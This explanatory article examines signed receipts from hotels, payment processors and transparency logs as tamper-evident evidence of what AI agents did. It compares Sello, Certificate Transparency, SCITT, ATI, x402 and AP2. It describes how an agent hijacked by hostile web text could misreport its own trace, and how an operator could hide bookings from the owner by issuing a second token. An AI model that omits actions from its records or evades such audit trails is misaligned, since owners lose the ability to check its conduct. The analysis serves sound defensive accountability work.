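# Counterparty-signed receipts as evidence of what AI agents did

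## Who keeps the record, and the model of certificate logs

An AI agent is software that sends requests to outside services on someone's behalf, for example to book rooms, pay bills or place orders. A counterparty receipt, or receipt, is a signed and timestamped statement about such a request, made by the service, payment processor or other agent that received it. Several projects proposed receipts for agents between 2024 and 2026 because the usual record of what an agent did comes from the party that runs it. Some of these designs borrow from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets anyone monitor the companies that vouch for the identity of websites.

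### Four records of one booking

Suppose someone tells an agent to book a hotel room for at most $300, and the agent books a non-refundable room at $480. The owner is the person who gave the instruction. The operator is the company that runs the agent's software, though an owner who runs an agent on a laptop at home is both. The hotel and the payment processor are the counterparties. Each of these four parties ends up with a record.

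| Party | What its record typically shows | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The instruction with its $300 limit, a confirmation message, a card statement | The owner, for private copies; the operator too, if the only full copy of the instruction sits in its app |
| Operator | A trace of the agent's run: prompts, the model's reasoning, the calls it made and the answers it got | The operator, and a compromised agent while it writes the trace |
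| Hotel | The room, the rate, the cancellation terms, perhaps the request as it arrived | The hotel |
| Payment processor | $480 from this card to this hotel at a given minute, normally without the cancellation terms | The processor, though the banks on either side hold matching entries |

The processor's entry shows the amount and very little else. The owner wants to know what the agent asked for and what the hotel offered, but only the operator and the hotel have that information, and both have something to lose. An operator facing a complaint would benefit from a trace in which the hotel's page advertised free cancellation at $290. The hotel would benefit from a booking record in which the agent chose the non-refundable rate with the price clearly displayed. Either could produce such a record by editing its own database, and the owner could not tell.

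*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the receiving service sign the record, and begins with the weakness of the operator's own records. Commercial monitoring tools such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect traces from inside the agent's own process. If hostile text on a web page has hijacked the agent, or its code is faulty, the code that misbehaves also writes the account of what it did. An operator with a reason to do so could also rewrite the trace before it reaches the owner. The argument rests on this opportunity, however many operators have used it. It applies equally to the hotel's database, so the proposals for receipts need a record that its author cannot change afterwards without being detected, rather than just a copy of what the hotel has on file.

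### Hashes, signatures and registries of keys

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, the hash function used in most of the systems discussed here, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input, such as $300 to $301, produces a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A hotel can therefore put a hash of the agent's request in a receipt instead of the request itself, and anyone who holds the original can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Figuera's protocol, Sello, does this for both the request and the reply, so the signed receipt is 467 bytes however long the exchange was.

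A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a key. The hotel keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the statement, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits that exact statement. If the hotel signs "14:02, non-refundable room, $480", the owner cannot change $480 to $300 on a private copy without breaking the signature, and the operator cannot make up a different receipt in the hotel's name. The hotel also cannot credibly deny later that it made the statement, a property called non-repudiation. The signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true, since a false statement signed by the hotel would also pass the check.

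The public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is, so the scheme needs a registry that matches each key to a named party. Sello's first version uses a plain file that maps a key's identifier to a service's name and public key. The registry's operator signs the file, and owners refresh their copy at least every 24 hours. A second list records which keys are no longer valid and when each became invalid. Figuera describes the file as a stopgap, which makes sense because whoever controls the registry could enter a false key under the hotel's name.

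A signed statement can still disappear or be replaced. The hotel could sign one receipt today and, next month, sign another with a different price and today's date. To prevent this substitution, someone has to record the statement where later changes can be detected.

### Append-only logs, and who watches them

A transparency log is a public list that grows at one end. Those who check it can detect whether its operator has altered or removed an entry. The log uses a Merkle tree, which reduces a long list to one hash. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original specification of the certificate logs, illustrates the tree with seven entries. In the drawing below, *a* to *f* are the hashes of the first six entries and *j* is the hash of the seventh. Each remaining letter is the hash of the two hashes beneath it, joined together.

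```
              root
            /      \
          k          l
        /   \      /   \
       g     h    i     j
      / \   / \  / \
     a   b c   d e  f
```

The log's operator signs the root, together with the number of entries, and publishes it. A change to any entry changes its hash, then the hash above that, and so on up to the root. (The log puts a different prefix in front of entries than in front of pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an upper node of the tree as an entry.)

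Suppose the fourth entry is the hotel's receipt. To show that it is in the log, the operator gives the owner three hashes, *c*, *g* and *l*. The owner hashes the receipt to get *d*, combines *c* with *d* to get *h*, *g* with *h* to get *k*, and *k* with *l* to get a root. If that matches the signed root, the receipt is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it stays short even for large logs. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log of agent actions on the owner's own computer, in which the proof takes 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, or fourteen 32-byte hashes. A log of a billion entries would need about thirty hashes.

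A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with every entry of a shorter one, in the same order. When the log held four entries, its root was *k*. Someone who recorded *k* needs only *l* to confirm that the present root is the hash of *k* and *l*, and hence that the first four entries are unchanged. A proof starting from three entries takes four hashes: *g*, *c*, *d* and *l*. The checker rebuilds the old root from *g* and *c*, then the present root from all four. If the operator had altered an early entry in the meantime, no set of hashes would fit both roots.

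All of this depends on someone else having kept the old root. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the machine could stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and build a new tree over them, and leaves that case for future work. The owner may be content with such a log, but the hotel would have no reason to accept it as evidence.

A public log has a subtler version of the same weakness. Its operator could keep two trees, show one to the owner and the other to everyone else, and supply valid proofs for both. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, concede that such a log can evade their auditing methods, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The usual remedy is to add witnesses, independent parties that countersign the log's signed root to attest that they have seen the log in a consistent state. An owner who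 accepts only countersigned roots can then be deceived only if the witnesses collude with the operator or fail to do their job.

### How a certificate gets its timestamp

Certificate logs record the certificates behind the padlock in a browser. Each certificate is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given website, signed by a company or other body called a certificate authority. A browser trusts many authorities, and any of them can sign for any site, so an authority that makes a mistake or is compromised by an attacker can let an impostor pose as a bank. Before the logs existed, the bank might never have found out. Laurie and colleagues set out to make every certificate visible.

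1. The authority submits the certificate to one or more logs. It may send a draft in advance, with a marker that stops browsers from accepting it, and the specification holds the authority to a wrongly issued draft just as if it were the real thing. The log checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on its list, mainly to keep spam out.
2. The log at once returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT. This is its operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay.
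3. The website's server presents the SCT along with the certificate when a browser connects. The browser checks the log's signature and, under the specification, rejects a certificate that has no valid SCT, a rule that browser makers came to enforce.
4. From time to time the log adds its new entries to the tree and signs the new root.
5. Anyone who has seen the SCT can later demand an inclusion proof. If the delay has run out and the log cannot supply one, the SCT is itself evidence that the log broke its promise. Meanwhile the owners of websites, or services they hire, read through the new entries for certificates they did not order.

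Logs issue a promise because adding entries to a large tree and publishing the result takes time, and neither certificate authorities nor website visitors want to wait. The log therefore signs first and adds the entry afterwards, and the checking happens later and elsewhere. For older logs, the common default for the delay was 86,400 seconds, or one day. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025), writing for Chrome's team, set a limit of one minute for a newer type of log. An SCT from one of these logs contains the entry's position in the list, so the log has to assign the position before it signs. In the discussion that followed, log engineers pointed out that an operator could still publish the entry shortly after assigning its position.

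A log's duty to add a certificate also begins when it issues an SCT, its signed promise to do so, not when someone submits the certificate. Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, reported that a log awaiting Chrome's approval contained entries whose timestamps implied that it had added them too late. The log's operator answered that it had never returned SCTs for them. On Ayer's reading of Chrome's policy, this would clear the operator if true, because the deadline applies only to certificates for which the log has issued an SCT.

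Chrome runs its own monitor to check that logs keep to these terms (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). The arrangement also assumes that nobody has stolen the log's signing key.

### What agent receipts take over, and what they change

The receipt scheme borrows from certificate logs the signed, timestamped statement that a party issues at once and others can later check against a log. In the hotel case, the hotel would answer the agent's request as usual, sign a receipt for it, and send the receipt to a log, which would return an inclusion proof. Figuera suggests that a service do the logging in the background so that the agent does not have to wait. The owner could fetch the receipt weeks later and check both the hotel's signature and the proof.

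An SCT, however, comes from the log, which has no stake in the certificate. The log is independent in role more than in ownership, since Let's Encrypt, for instance, both issues certificates and runs logs. But an SCT does not certify that the certificate is correct, and it is hard to see what a log's operator would ordinarily gain by signing a false SCT. A receipt comes from a party to the transaction. The hotel keeps the $480 if the booking stands, and a receipt that records the agent as choosing the non-refundable rate helps it do so. The hotel also writes the time into the receipt. Figuera notes that a service whose key has been compromised can backdate that time, so Sello uses the time the log accepted the receipt to decide whether a revoked key was still valid.

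An SCT and a receipt differ in content as much as in who signs them. In an SCT, the log's operator promises to log a certificate, and anyone can test that promise by waiting out the delay and then asking for the inclusion proof. In a receipt, the hotel asserts that a past exchange happened. Only the hotel and the agent's side saw that exchange, so nothing the log can produce will confirm or refute the assertion. The inclusion proof shows that the hotel's statement has been in the log, unchanged, since a certain time, but not whether the agent really asked for the non-refundable room.

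A receipt is more like the certificate itself, in which an authority also makes a claim about the world outside the log. Certificate Transparency deals with false certificates by exposing them to someone who can recognize them. A bank, for example, knows which certificates it ordered. An agent's owner is less able to recognize a false receipt because they were absent from the booking, which is why they wanted a receipt. An owner who had set a limit of $300 would notice a price of $480 at once, but would probably miss a false line about cancellation terms.

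### Another meaning of "receipt"

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, uses "receipt" for something else. Its SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) group has generalised certificate logs to signed statements about goods and software. In the group's architecture, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), a "Receipt" is the log's own signed proof that it has registered a statement. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942, Steele, Birkholz and colleagues) defines the format. To check a receipt, a verifier recomputes the root from the entry and the proof, then verifies the log's signature over that root. Under these standards, the hotel's signed account of the booking would be a "Signed Statement", the log's proof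 would be the "Receipt", and the two together would be a "Transparent Statement". The log must register the statement before it releases the proof, so a SCITT receipt is evidence that registration has already happened, while an SCT is only a promise to register.

Work on agents already uses both senses of "receipt". *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes an audit log for AI agents that issues receipts in the SCITT sense. The platform that governs the agents signs the entries and runs the log, and no counterparty signs anything. Every such log must accept five kinds of event, all concerning the agent's identity, such as its creation, suspension and revocation. An agent could hold a valid receipt from such a log even if the log contained no record of the $480 room.

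## The view that the receiving service should sign and publish

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera proposes that the hotel itself record the $480 booking in a public log. Figuera argues that an agent that may be under an attacker's control should not write the record of its own conduct, and that the service that received the request should write it instead. The argument for the first claim is close to conclusive. The argument for the second is also good, but it needs more assumptions, including one about who issues the agent's credentials.

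### Why the agent's side cannot vouch for itself

Suppose an operator claims that its agent never pays more than $300 for a room. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that nobody can confirm a claim of this kind from the operator's own records. In one version of a month, the agent books a single room at $280. In another, it also books a room at $480, but the operator leaves that booking out of its trace. The trace is identical in both versions, so any rule based only on the trace must give the same verdict for both, and "true" would be wrong in the second. The only safe verdict is that the claim is undecidable. This holds even if the operator can only omit entries and never invents them.

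Signing the trace does not help, because the omission comes before the signature. Chaining the entries together by their hashes, or leaving the latest hash with an outsider, protects only what somebody recorded. Dai and colleagues, whose preprint Zhao cites, tested a hash chain over the log kept by a harness, the software that runs an agent. The chain flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. This is roughly what one would expect mathematically, and 28 faults is a small set, so the experiment mainly illustrates the argument.

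Financial auditors have long used the same principle to test whether a company's books are complete. They start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace each item into the books. Zhao accordingly asks every deployment to name a second writer, outside the control of the agent and the team that runs it, for each kind of consequential action. In the worked example, the agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. The second writer is another team in the same company. Zhao therefore calls for an independent record but does not say that the receiving service has to write it.

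The hotel does have an advantage over a gateway, because every booking there must go through its booking system, however the request travelled. A gateway records only the traffic routed through it, so it misses anything a hijacked agent does over another connection. An independent record can confirm the operator's claim only if it would show any violation, and a gateway's record meets that condition only if no action can get around the gateway. But the hotel's records cover only that hotel, and would not show a room the agent booked at another one.

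However, Zhao's model assumes that the independent writer is accurate. This is reasonable for a mail gateway, which has nothing to gain from an email, but less so for a hotel that keeps the $480.

A sender's record is also poor evidence that a request arrived. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program for reviewing disputes between organisations whose agents exchange messages. The program accepts the claim that a message arrived only if the receiver signed a statement saying so. A successful network transfer or the message's presence in a log is not enough. The signed statement, called an admission receipt, records that the receiver admitted a particular message under a particular version of its own policy. A receipt from the hotel would show that the agent's request got in, but not that the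 hotel then reserved a room. The parties keep the receipt in a bundle of evidence that a reviewer can check offline. Alshammari and Bahsi ran the prototype on synthetic healthcare workflows and tested the receipts in a separate revision of the code.

Figuera adds that someone who has hijacked the agent can falsify its whole trace at once, but would need the signing key of every service the agent dealt with to falsify all the receipts. A key stolen from the hotel could not be used to forge a receipt from the payment processor.

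### The attacker and the four properties

Sello's threat model assumes the attacker controls both the agent and its operator. Such an attacker can rewrite every trace and submit any bytes to the log, but does not hold the services' signing keys, so an owner who checks signatures will reject the forgeries. The model also assumes that at least one of the services is honest, but one service's honesty does not make another's receipts true. If the processor is honest and the hotel is not, the owner receives a true receipt for $480 and a false one about the cancellation terms. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, which helps only where those services saw the same fact.

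Sello combines four properties against this attacker:

- The service signs the receipt with its own key, so neither the agent nor the operator can produce one.
- The service encrypts the receipt to the owner, because the log is public and the owner's travel plans are private.
- The service publishes the encrypted receipt to a witnessed log, so that nobody can replace it later unnoticed.
- The owner finds receipts by a reference computed from the agent's access token, the signed credential that the agent shows to a service to prove that it may act.

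The last property matters because an owner who had to ask the operator for receipts would be relying on the party the scheme is meant to check.

### The booking, from token to log entry

Before any booking, the owner generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. A token issuer, such as a login provider, creates and signs an access token for the agent that contains the owner's public key. The issuer can also specify in the token which logs should hold the receipts. The agent then asks the hotel for a room and presents the token.

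1. The hotel checks the issuer's signature on the token and takes the owner's public key from it.
2. It makes the booking, or turns the request down if its own rules forbid it.
3. It writes a short receipt body describing the action.
4. It encrypts the body to the owner's key with Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), a standard method that uses fresh randomness for every message.
5. It attaches a readable header and signs the header and the encrypted body together.
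6. It sends this signed envelope to a log that the token lists, or to one of its own choosing if the token lists none.
7. The log adds the envelope and returns an inclusion proof.

Neither the agent nor the operator takes part in the procedure after the request arrives. Weeks later, the owner can reconstruct what happened from a copy of the token.

1. The owner hashes the token to get the reference. It has to be the exact token that the agent presented, byte for byte, because a program that decodes the token and encodes it again may produce a different hash.
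2. The owner asks each log they trust for entries with that reference.
3. For each entry, the owner compares the log address in the header with the log that supplied it, so that an entry copied in from elsewhere does not pass.
4. The owner checks the inclusion proof against a root that the witnesses have countersigned.
5. The owner looks up the hotel's public key in the registry and checks the hotel's signature.
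6. The owner decrypts the body and reads it.

A receipt is valid only if every step from the third onwards succeeds. The last step, decryption, takes the header as an input and fails if that header differs from the one the hotel used. Without this check, a dishonest restaurant could copy the hotel's encrypted body from the public log, attach its own header, sign the result and pass it off as its own receipt.

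Because the hotel signs the encrypted body, an arbitrator can confirm that the envelope came from the hotel without being able to read it. According to the project's README, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *sello* page, reading the contents requires the owner's private key or a viewer key that the owner has delegated. An owner who loses the private key loses the contents of every past receipt, and version 0.1 of the protocol has no means of recovery. Figuera sketches a variant in which the service would also encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key, but has not built it.

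### What the receipt contains

| Part | Field | In the hotel's receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Header, readable by anyone | Key identifier | Which key the hotel signed with |
| Header | Token reference | The SHA-256 hash of the agent's access token |
| Header | Log address | Where the hotel published the receipt |
| Body, readable only with the owner's key | Timestamp | The time by the hotel's own clock |
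| Body | Action type | A label for the operation, such as "book room" |
| Body | Input hash | The hash of the agent's request |
| Body | Output hash | The hash of the hotel's reply |
| Signature | | The hotel's signature over the header and the encrypted body |

The readable header means that anyone watching the log can see that some token was used at this hotel, though not for what.

The $480 price and the cancellation terms are in the request and the reply, and the receipt holds only hashes of those messages. To learn the price, the owner needs a copy of the messages from the operator or the hotel, and can use the hashes to detect any alteration. If both decline to supply a copy, the receipt still proves that the hotel recorded a room booking at 14:02, but it doesn't show the price. The owner therefore still depends on the two parties with something to lose for the details a dispute would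 be about. An owner who receives a copy of each exchange as it happens avoids this problem.

### How the owner's key reaches the hotel

The hotel may never have dealt with the owner before the agent contacted it, so it needs a trustworthy way to learn the owner's encryption key. Sello puts the key inside the access token. The token is a JSON Web Signature, which is text that anyone holding it can read, with the issuer's signature attached. If a hijacked agent replaced the owner's key with an attacker's, the signature would no longer be valid and the hotel would reject the token.

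Figuera searched the relevant standards for an earlier token that carries a recipient's encryption key and found none. The closest was DPoP, an internet standard that ties a token to a *signing* key, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it.

The hotel has only the issuer's signature to show that the key in the token is the owner's, so the scheme depends on the issuer. The threat model assumes that the attacker controls the operator, but the operator of a hosted agent could easily also issue its tokens. It could then put its own public key in the token in place of the owner's. The signature would still be valid, so the hotel would follow the protocol correctly and encrypt the receipt to the operator. An owner with a copy of the token could still find the entry, confirm the hotel's signature and see that the key in the token is someone else's, but could not read the encrypted body.

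A more careful operator could avoid leaving this clue by issuing two tokens. The first would contain the owner's real key, and the operator would give the owner a copy and use it for ordinary bookings. The second would contain the operator's own key and be used for bookings the operator wants to hide. When the owner looks up the only token they know of, they would find receipts that pass every check, but the receipt for the $480 room would not be among them.

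Even then, the operator cannot forge the hotel's signature or alter a receipt, so any receipt the owner sees is genuine. But the operator now decides which receipts the owner can find and read. This defeats two of Sello's four properties, encryption to the owner and lookup by token, without breaking any cryptography.

Sello therefore protects an owner against the operator only if someone other than the operator issues the tokens. The owner could use a login provider where the owner, not the operator, controls the account. Or the hotel could issue the token after the owner logs in on its website, as online services do when a user connects an outside app, and take the key directly from the owner. A dishonest hotel could then record the wrong key, though it could just as easily issue no receipt. An owner who runs the agent on a laptop at home is both operator and issuer, and the danger is that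 a hijacked agent could reach the issuer's signing key on the same machine.

### What the benchmarks measured

Figuera timed the reference implementation on an Apple M2 laptop that was also doing other work. Each trial built a token, created a receipt, passed it to a simulated log running in the same process, and carried out the owner's checks. The largest test used ten runs of 1,000 receipts, with 500 untimed warm-up rounds before each run. The figures below are medians across the ten runs.

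| Operation | Typical time | Slowest 1% take longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Create a receipt (service) | 0.45 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Verify one receipt (owner) | 0.28 ms | 1.03 ms |
| Verify a batch, per receipt (owner) | 0.32 ms | not reported |

The batch figure is higher than the median for a single receipt, probably because it is an average and slow cases raise it.

The envelope is 467 bytes. The body takes 234 bytes, and encryption adds a 32-byte one-time key and a 16-byte integrity tag, which makes 282. The header takes 112 bytes, the signature 64, and packaging the remaining few.

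On these numbers, the cryptography is fast enough that it should not prevent adoption. A service that handled 1,000 calls a second would use about 45% of one processor core on receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The figures exclude network delays because no receipt left the laptop. A hosted log adds a round trip for every submission, and some logs add entries only in batches. Logging in the background, as Figuera suggests, spares the agent that wait, but for a time the booking exists and its receipt is not yet in any log. If the background job fails, the owner is not notified.

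Figuera also compared Sello with seven neighbouring systems on the four properties, and only Sello had all of them. AgentROA, a draft submitted to the IETF, got full marks for publication. Signet and Attested Intelligence got one partial mark each, and the other four systems got nothing. Figuera did the scoring and used Sello's own goals as the criteria, so the comparison shows that the combination is unusual, but not whether it is the right one. The scoring may also be strict. According to the README on Pkg Stats, each of Sello's closest neighbours, including Agent Receipts, has one or two of the four properties, but Agent Receipts scores zero in the paper.

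### A receiver that keeps its own log

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) also has the receiving organisation sign a record of what the agent did, but does not have it published. Each organisation runs a checkpoint in front of its own agents and has a certificate authority for them. Two organisations that want to work together first exchange their authorities' public keys.

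Say that the owner's agent belongs to a travel company and that an agent of the hotel's answers it. The travel company's agent signs its request and attaches its certificate. The hotel's checkpoint verifies both, confirms that the hotel's own agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions, and tests each database read or write against a short list of rules. For each action that it allows, it adds an entry to the hotel's log with the requesting agent's identifier, the model that acted, the time, the tool, and a hash of the tool's arguments. Each entry includes the hash of the one before, and the hotel signs it. (The prototype would in fact refuse the $480 booking, because one of its rules lets a request from another organisation read records but never write them. A hotel would have to relax that.)

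Like a Sello receipt, the entry records the time, the operation and the hash of the input. It also identifies the agent by the agent's own key, whereas Sello identifies the agent only by its token. The entry has no hash of the reply, so it would preserve the agent's request but not the hotel's answer.

The larger difference is that ATI gives the owner no copy of the record and no way to look one up, so an owner with a complaint would have to ask the hotel for its log. Nguyen and Husain tested how well that log resists tampering. Changing an entry's identity, model, time, tool or argument hash broke the chain at that entry, and so did forging a signature. Deleting entries from the end, where the most recent booking sits, went unnoticed because nothing records how long the chain should be. They also concede that anyone with the organisation's logging key could build an alternative history that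 passes every check, and in a dispute with the owner, the hotel holds that key.

They claim non-repudiation for the log, meaning that an agent cannot later deny an action recorded in it so long as nobody has stolen the signing key. That claim goes further than the design supports. The agent signs its request, but the log entry as they describe it does not include that signature. The entry is the hotel's statement about the agent, and the hotel could write one for a request it never received. The same is true of a Sello receipt.

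ATI's headline result, a rise in the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, comes from the checks that block requests and not from the log, which blocks nothing. The simulation also ran eight organisations in a single process with one shared log, so it did not test the recommended design, in which each organisation has its own log. Adding an entry took about 24 microseconds, compared with 450 for creating a Sello receipt. The two teams used different machines and programming languages, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of how much time encryption and the rest of Sello's procedure take. Both times are tiny compared with a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds.

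Nguyen and Husain suggest strengthening the record with outside witnesses or by storing the log's state with an outside party. Either would make it much harder for the hotel to rewrite the log unnoticed. The owner would still need the hotel's cooperation to see the entry about their own booking, and Sello's lookup by token is meant to remove that need.

### The state of the software

Sello's published software is still in the 0.1 series. Pkg Stats lists the JavaScript package at version 0.1.15, and the *Sello Python SDK* page on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, shows version 0.1.13, dated 16 June 2026. A developer can wrap an existing function in a line or two of code. A similar wrapper works for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The wrapper checks the agent's token before the function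 runs and issues a receipt afterwards. According to PyPI, the Python package covers only the service's side, and owners read their receipts with a separate command-line tool.

Sello's README on Pkg Stats lists two features as future work, live verification of proofs from Rekor, a public log for software signatures, and the handling of service identities in production. Until those exist, an owner cannot use the released software to carry out the fourth and fifth steps of the check above against Rekor and a registry fit for real services. The README also states that Sello does not prove that every service is honest or that the agent called every service it should have.

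The project describes itself as an early draft and invites adversarial review, but nobody outside it appears to have published one. According to Figuera, no services had adopted Sello in 2026. Zhao and Nguyen and Husain both argue that year for records that the agent's own side does not write, but neither cites the project.

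## The view that receipts belong inside the payment

An owner can rely on a Sello receipt only if somebody runs a log, its witnesses, a key registry and an independent token issuer. Payment protocols for agents need far less. The buyer's side and the seller's side sign statements for each other during the payment, and each keeps the statements it receives. No public log is involved.

There is a good case for putting receipts inside the payment. Most complaints about an agent's purchase end up as complaints about a charge, and the parties to a payment are already checking one another. A hotel holds back the room until it knows it will be paid, and the processor won't move money without an authorisation. Adding a signature to a step that already runs takes almost no extra work, and the protocol can make a later step depend on it. A hotel that wants its money also has a reason to sign.

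Receipts still offer some protection without a log. Once the owner's side holds the hotel's signed statement that a room cost $480, the hotel cannot swap it for another without being caught, because the owner could produce both. Leaving out the log also keeps outsiders from learning that the agent dealt with the hotel, which they could read in the header of a Sello receipt. In *Cedulon*, a draft standard for auditing what agents spend, Dogru (2026) traces the approach to the long-standing accounting practice of comparing a firm's own ledgers with outside statements, and to Grigg's "triple-entry" idea, which added signatures on both sides.

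The approach does not cover actions that involve no payment. If an agent deletes a folder or emails a contract to the wrong client, nobody signs a receipt. When there is a payment, the receipt usually reaches the owner through the agent, which can fail to pass it on.

### Paying for a web request with x402

When a browser or program asks a web server for something, the server's answer starts with a status code. 200 means success, and 402 means "Payment Required". x402 Foundation's *x402 Go Package* (2026) describes x402 as a standard for using the second code to charge small amounts in cryptocurrency. Sava (2026) presents an account by Melvin Philips, an engineer at Lead Bank, of how a purchase runs:

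1. The agent asks the server for something that has a price.
2. The server answers 402 and attaches a quote with the price, the accepted means of payment and the place to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for those terms and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server, often through an intermediary called a facilitator, checks the authorisation and settles the payment.
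5. The server answers 200 and returns what the agent asked for, with a confirmation such as a transaction reference and a time.

Each authorisation works once, so an agent that repeats a request after a network error does not pay twice. The agent needs no account with the seller and no stored card.

An optional extension, which x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* documents, adds the seller's signature to both answers. On the 402 answer the server signs an offer for each way of paying that it accepts. On the 200 answer, after a successful payment, it signs a receipt and puts it in a header of the response. These are all the fields:

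| Field | Signed offer (402) | Signed receipt (200) |
|---|---|---|
| `resourceUrl`, the web address requested | Yes | Yes |
| `network`, the blockchain used | Yes | Yes |
| `offerType`, the payment scheme | Yes | No |
| `amount`, in the currency's smallest unit | Yes | No |
| `payTo`, the seller's payment address | Yes | No |
| `validUntil`, when the offer expires | Yes, five minutes ahead by default | No |
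| `payer`, the buyer's wallet address | No | Yes |
| `issuedAt`, the time of signing | No | Yes |
| `txHash`, the blockchain transaction | No | Optional, off by default |

### Tying the seller's key to a domain

The server can sign in either of two formats. The simpler one is EIP-712, a standard for signing structured data with an Ethereum key. A verifier can compute the signer's blockchain address from the signature, but has to find out separately whose address it is. The other format is JSON Web Signature, which Sello uses for its tokens. It works with several common types of key, and the server identifies itself by its domain name.

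The hotel links a key to its domain by publishing a file at a fixed place on its website, `/.well-known/did.json`, that lists the public keys allowed to sign for the hotel. (The "did" stands for decentralised identifier.) A verifier downloads the file and looks for the key. A hotel that signs with EIP-712 can list its blockchain address in the same file.

The domain therefore serves the same purpose as Sello's registry, and no outside registrar can enter a false key under the hotel's name. But the hotel can edit the file at any time, and the developers concede that a verifier will not find a key the hotel has already removed. A hotel could remove the key on the day a complaint arrives, and an arbitrator would give little weight to the owner's saved copy of the file because the file is unsigned. For stronger guarantees, the developers refer sellers to other companies' services, which offer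 dated records of keys, some of them on a blockchain. This brings back a public record, but of keys rather than purchases.

The developers also advise sellers to sign receipts with a different key from that of the wallet that receives the money, so that a thief who steals one key cannot both forge receipts and spend the money.

### Whether an x402 receipt proves delivery

x402's developers say that offers prove the server committed to specific terms and that "receipts prove delivery". The list of fields does not support either claim well.

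Suppose the hotel sells rooms through x402, all from one web address. At 13:59 its server signs an offer of $290. At 14:01, after the last room at that price sells, it signs one for $480. The agent pays $480 at 14:02. The receipt contains the web address, the network, the agent's wallet address and the time, but not the price. To pair a receipt with an offer, the software supplied to buyers checks that the web address and network match, that the payer is one of the buyer's own wallets, and that the receipt is less than an hour old. Both offers pass these checks, so an operator who wanted to hide the higher price could show the owner the $290 offer with the genuine receipt.

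The seller can fix this by changing a setting to include the transaction hash in the receipt, which lets anyone look up the payment on the blockchain and read the amount. By default, the receipt omits the hash for privacy but still includes the payer's address. An investigator could search that address for a payment to the hotel at about 14:02. This should work for a single booking, but it would be much less certain for an agent that buys from the same seller every few seconds at changing prices.

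No setting supplies the missing evidence of delivery. The server signs the receipt because it returned code 200 after a payment, and the receipt has no hash of the response. A refundable booking, a non-refundable booking and a blank page sent with code 200 would all produce the same fields. The offer commits the hotel to an amount for a web address, but it also does not describe what the hotel will supply there. The hotel could put the rate and its terms in the web address, but the extension does not require this.

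The receipt does establish that the holder of the hotel's key stated, at 14:02, that this wallet had paid for this web address and that the server had answered successfully. Few buyers would want more for the purchase in the developers' example, a data query at a tenth of a cent. The developers also suggest attaching receipts to reviews as a "Verified Purchase" mark, and the fields are enough for that as long as the seller did not pay itself. A dispute over cancellation terms needs more evidence. Two more hashes, one of the accepted offer and one of the server's answer, would add 64 bytes and bring the receipt roughly level with Sello's.

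### Mandates, offers and receipts in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, covers more of the purchase. Eco, a payments company, dates version 0.2.0 to April 2026. AP2's central document is the mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, goes to the merchant. The payment mandate, which covers the money, goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet) that holds the owner's means of payment, to the merchant's payment processor and, where there is one, to the card network.

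The designers assume, in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, that nobody can stop hostile text from taking over an agent. They therefore count every language model in the chain as a possible attacker, as Figuera does, and require ordinary deterministic code to do all the checking. An owner who is present approves the finished purchase. An owner who is away signs *open* mandates, which set limits, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates for one particular purchase within them. In the hotel case:

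1. The agent drafts the open mandates, with a maximum of $300. The owner reads and approves them on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model controls. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
2. The agent picks a room, and the hotel signs a checkout that lists the item and price.
3. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate that includes the hotel's signed checkout, and a closed payment mandate that contains the amount, the payee and a hash of the checkout.
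4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate against the owner's limits and releases a payment token.
5. The hotel checks that the checkout mandate matches its latest checkout and the owner's limits, then passes the token to its processor.
6. The processor checks the payment mandate and takes the money. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the hotel signs a checkout receipt.

The credential provider must refuse a mandate that breaks a limit, so it would stop the $480 booking. Stopping the booking is better than having a receipt for it, but this works only if the limit is right, and the agent drafts the mandate. A hijacked agent could set the limit at $500, and the owner would have to notice the figure on the screen.

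The cancellation terms are harder because AP2 defines limits on merchants, items, amounts, payment methods and dates, but none on refundability. An owner could allow only the item number of the refundable rate, if the hotel gives that rate its own number. Developers may also define new limits, but a party must treat any limit it does not recognise as failed. A hotel unfamiliar with a "refundable only" limit would therefore have to turn the agent away or ask for the owner's approval.

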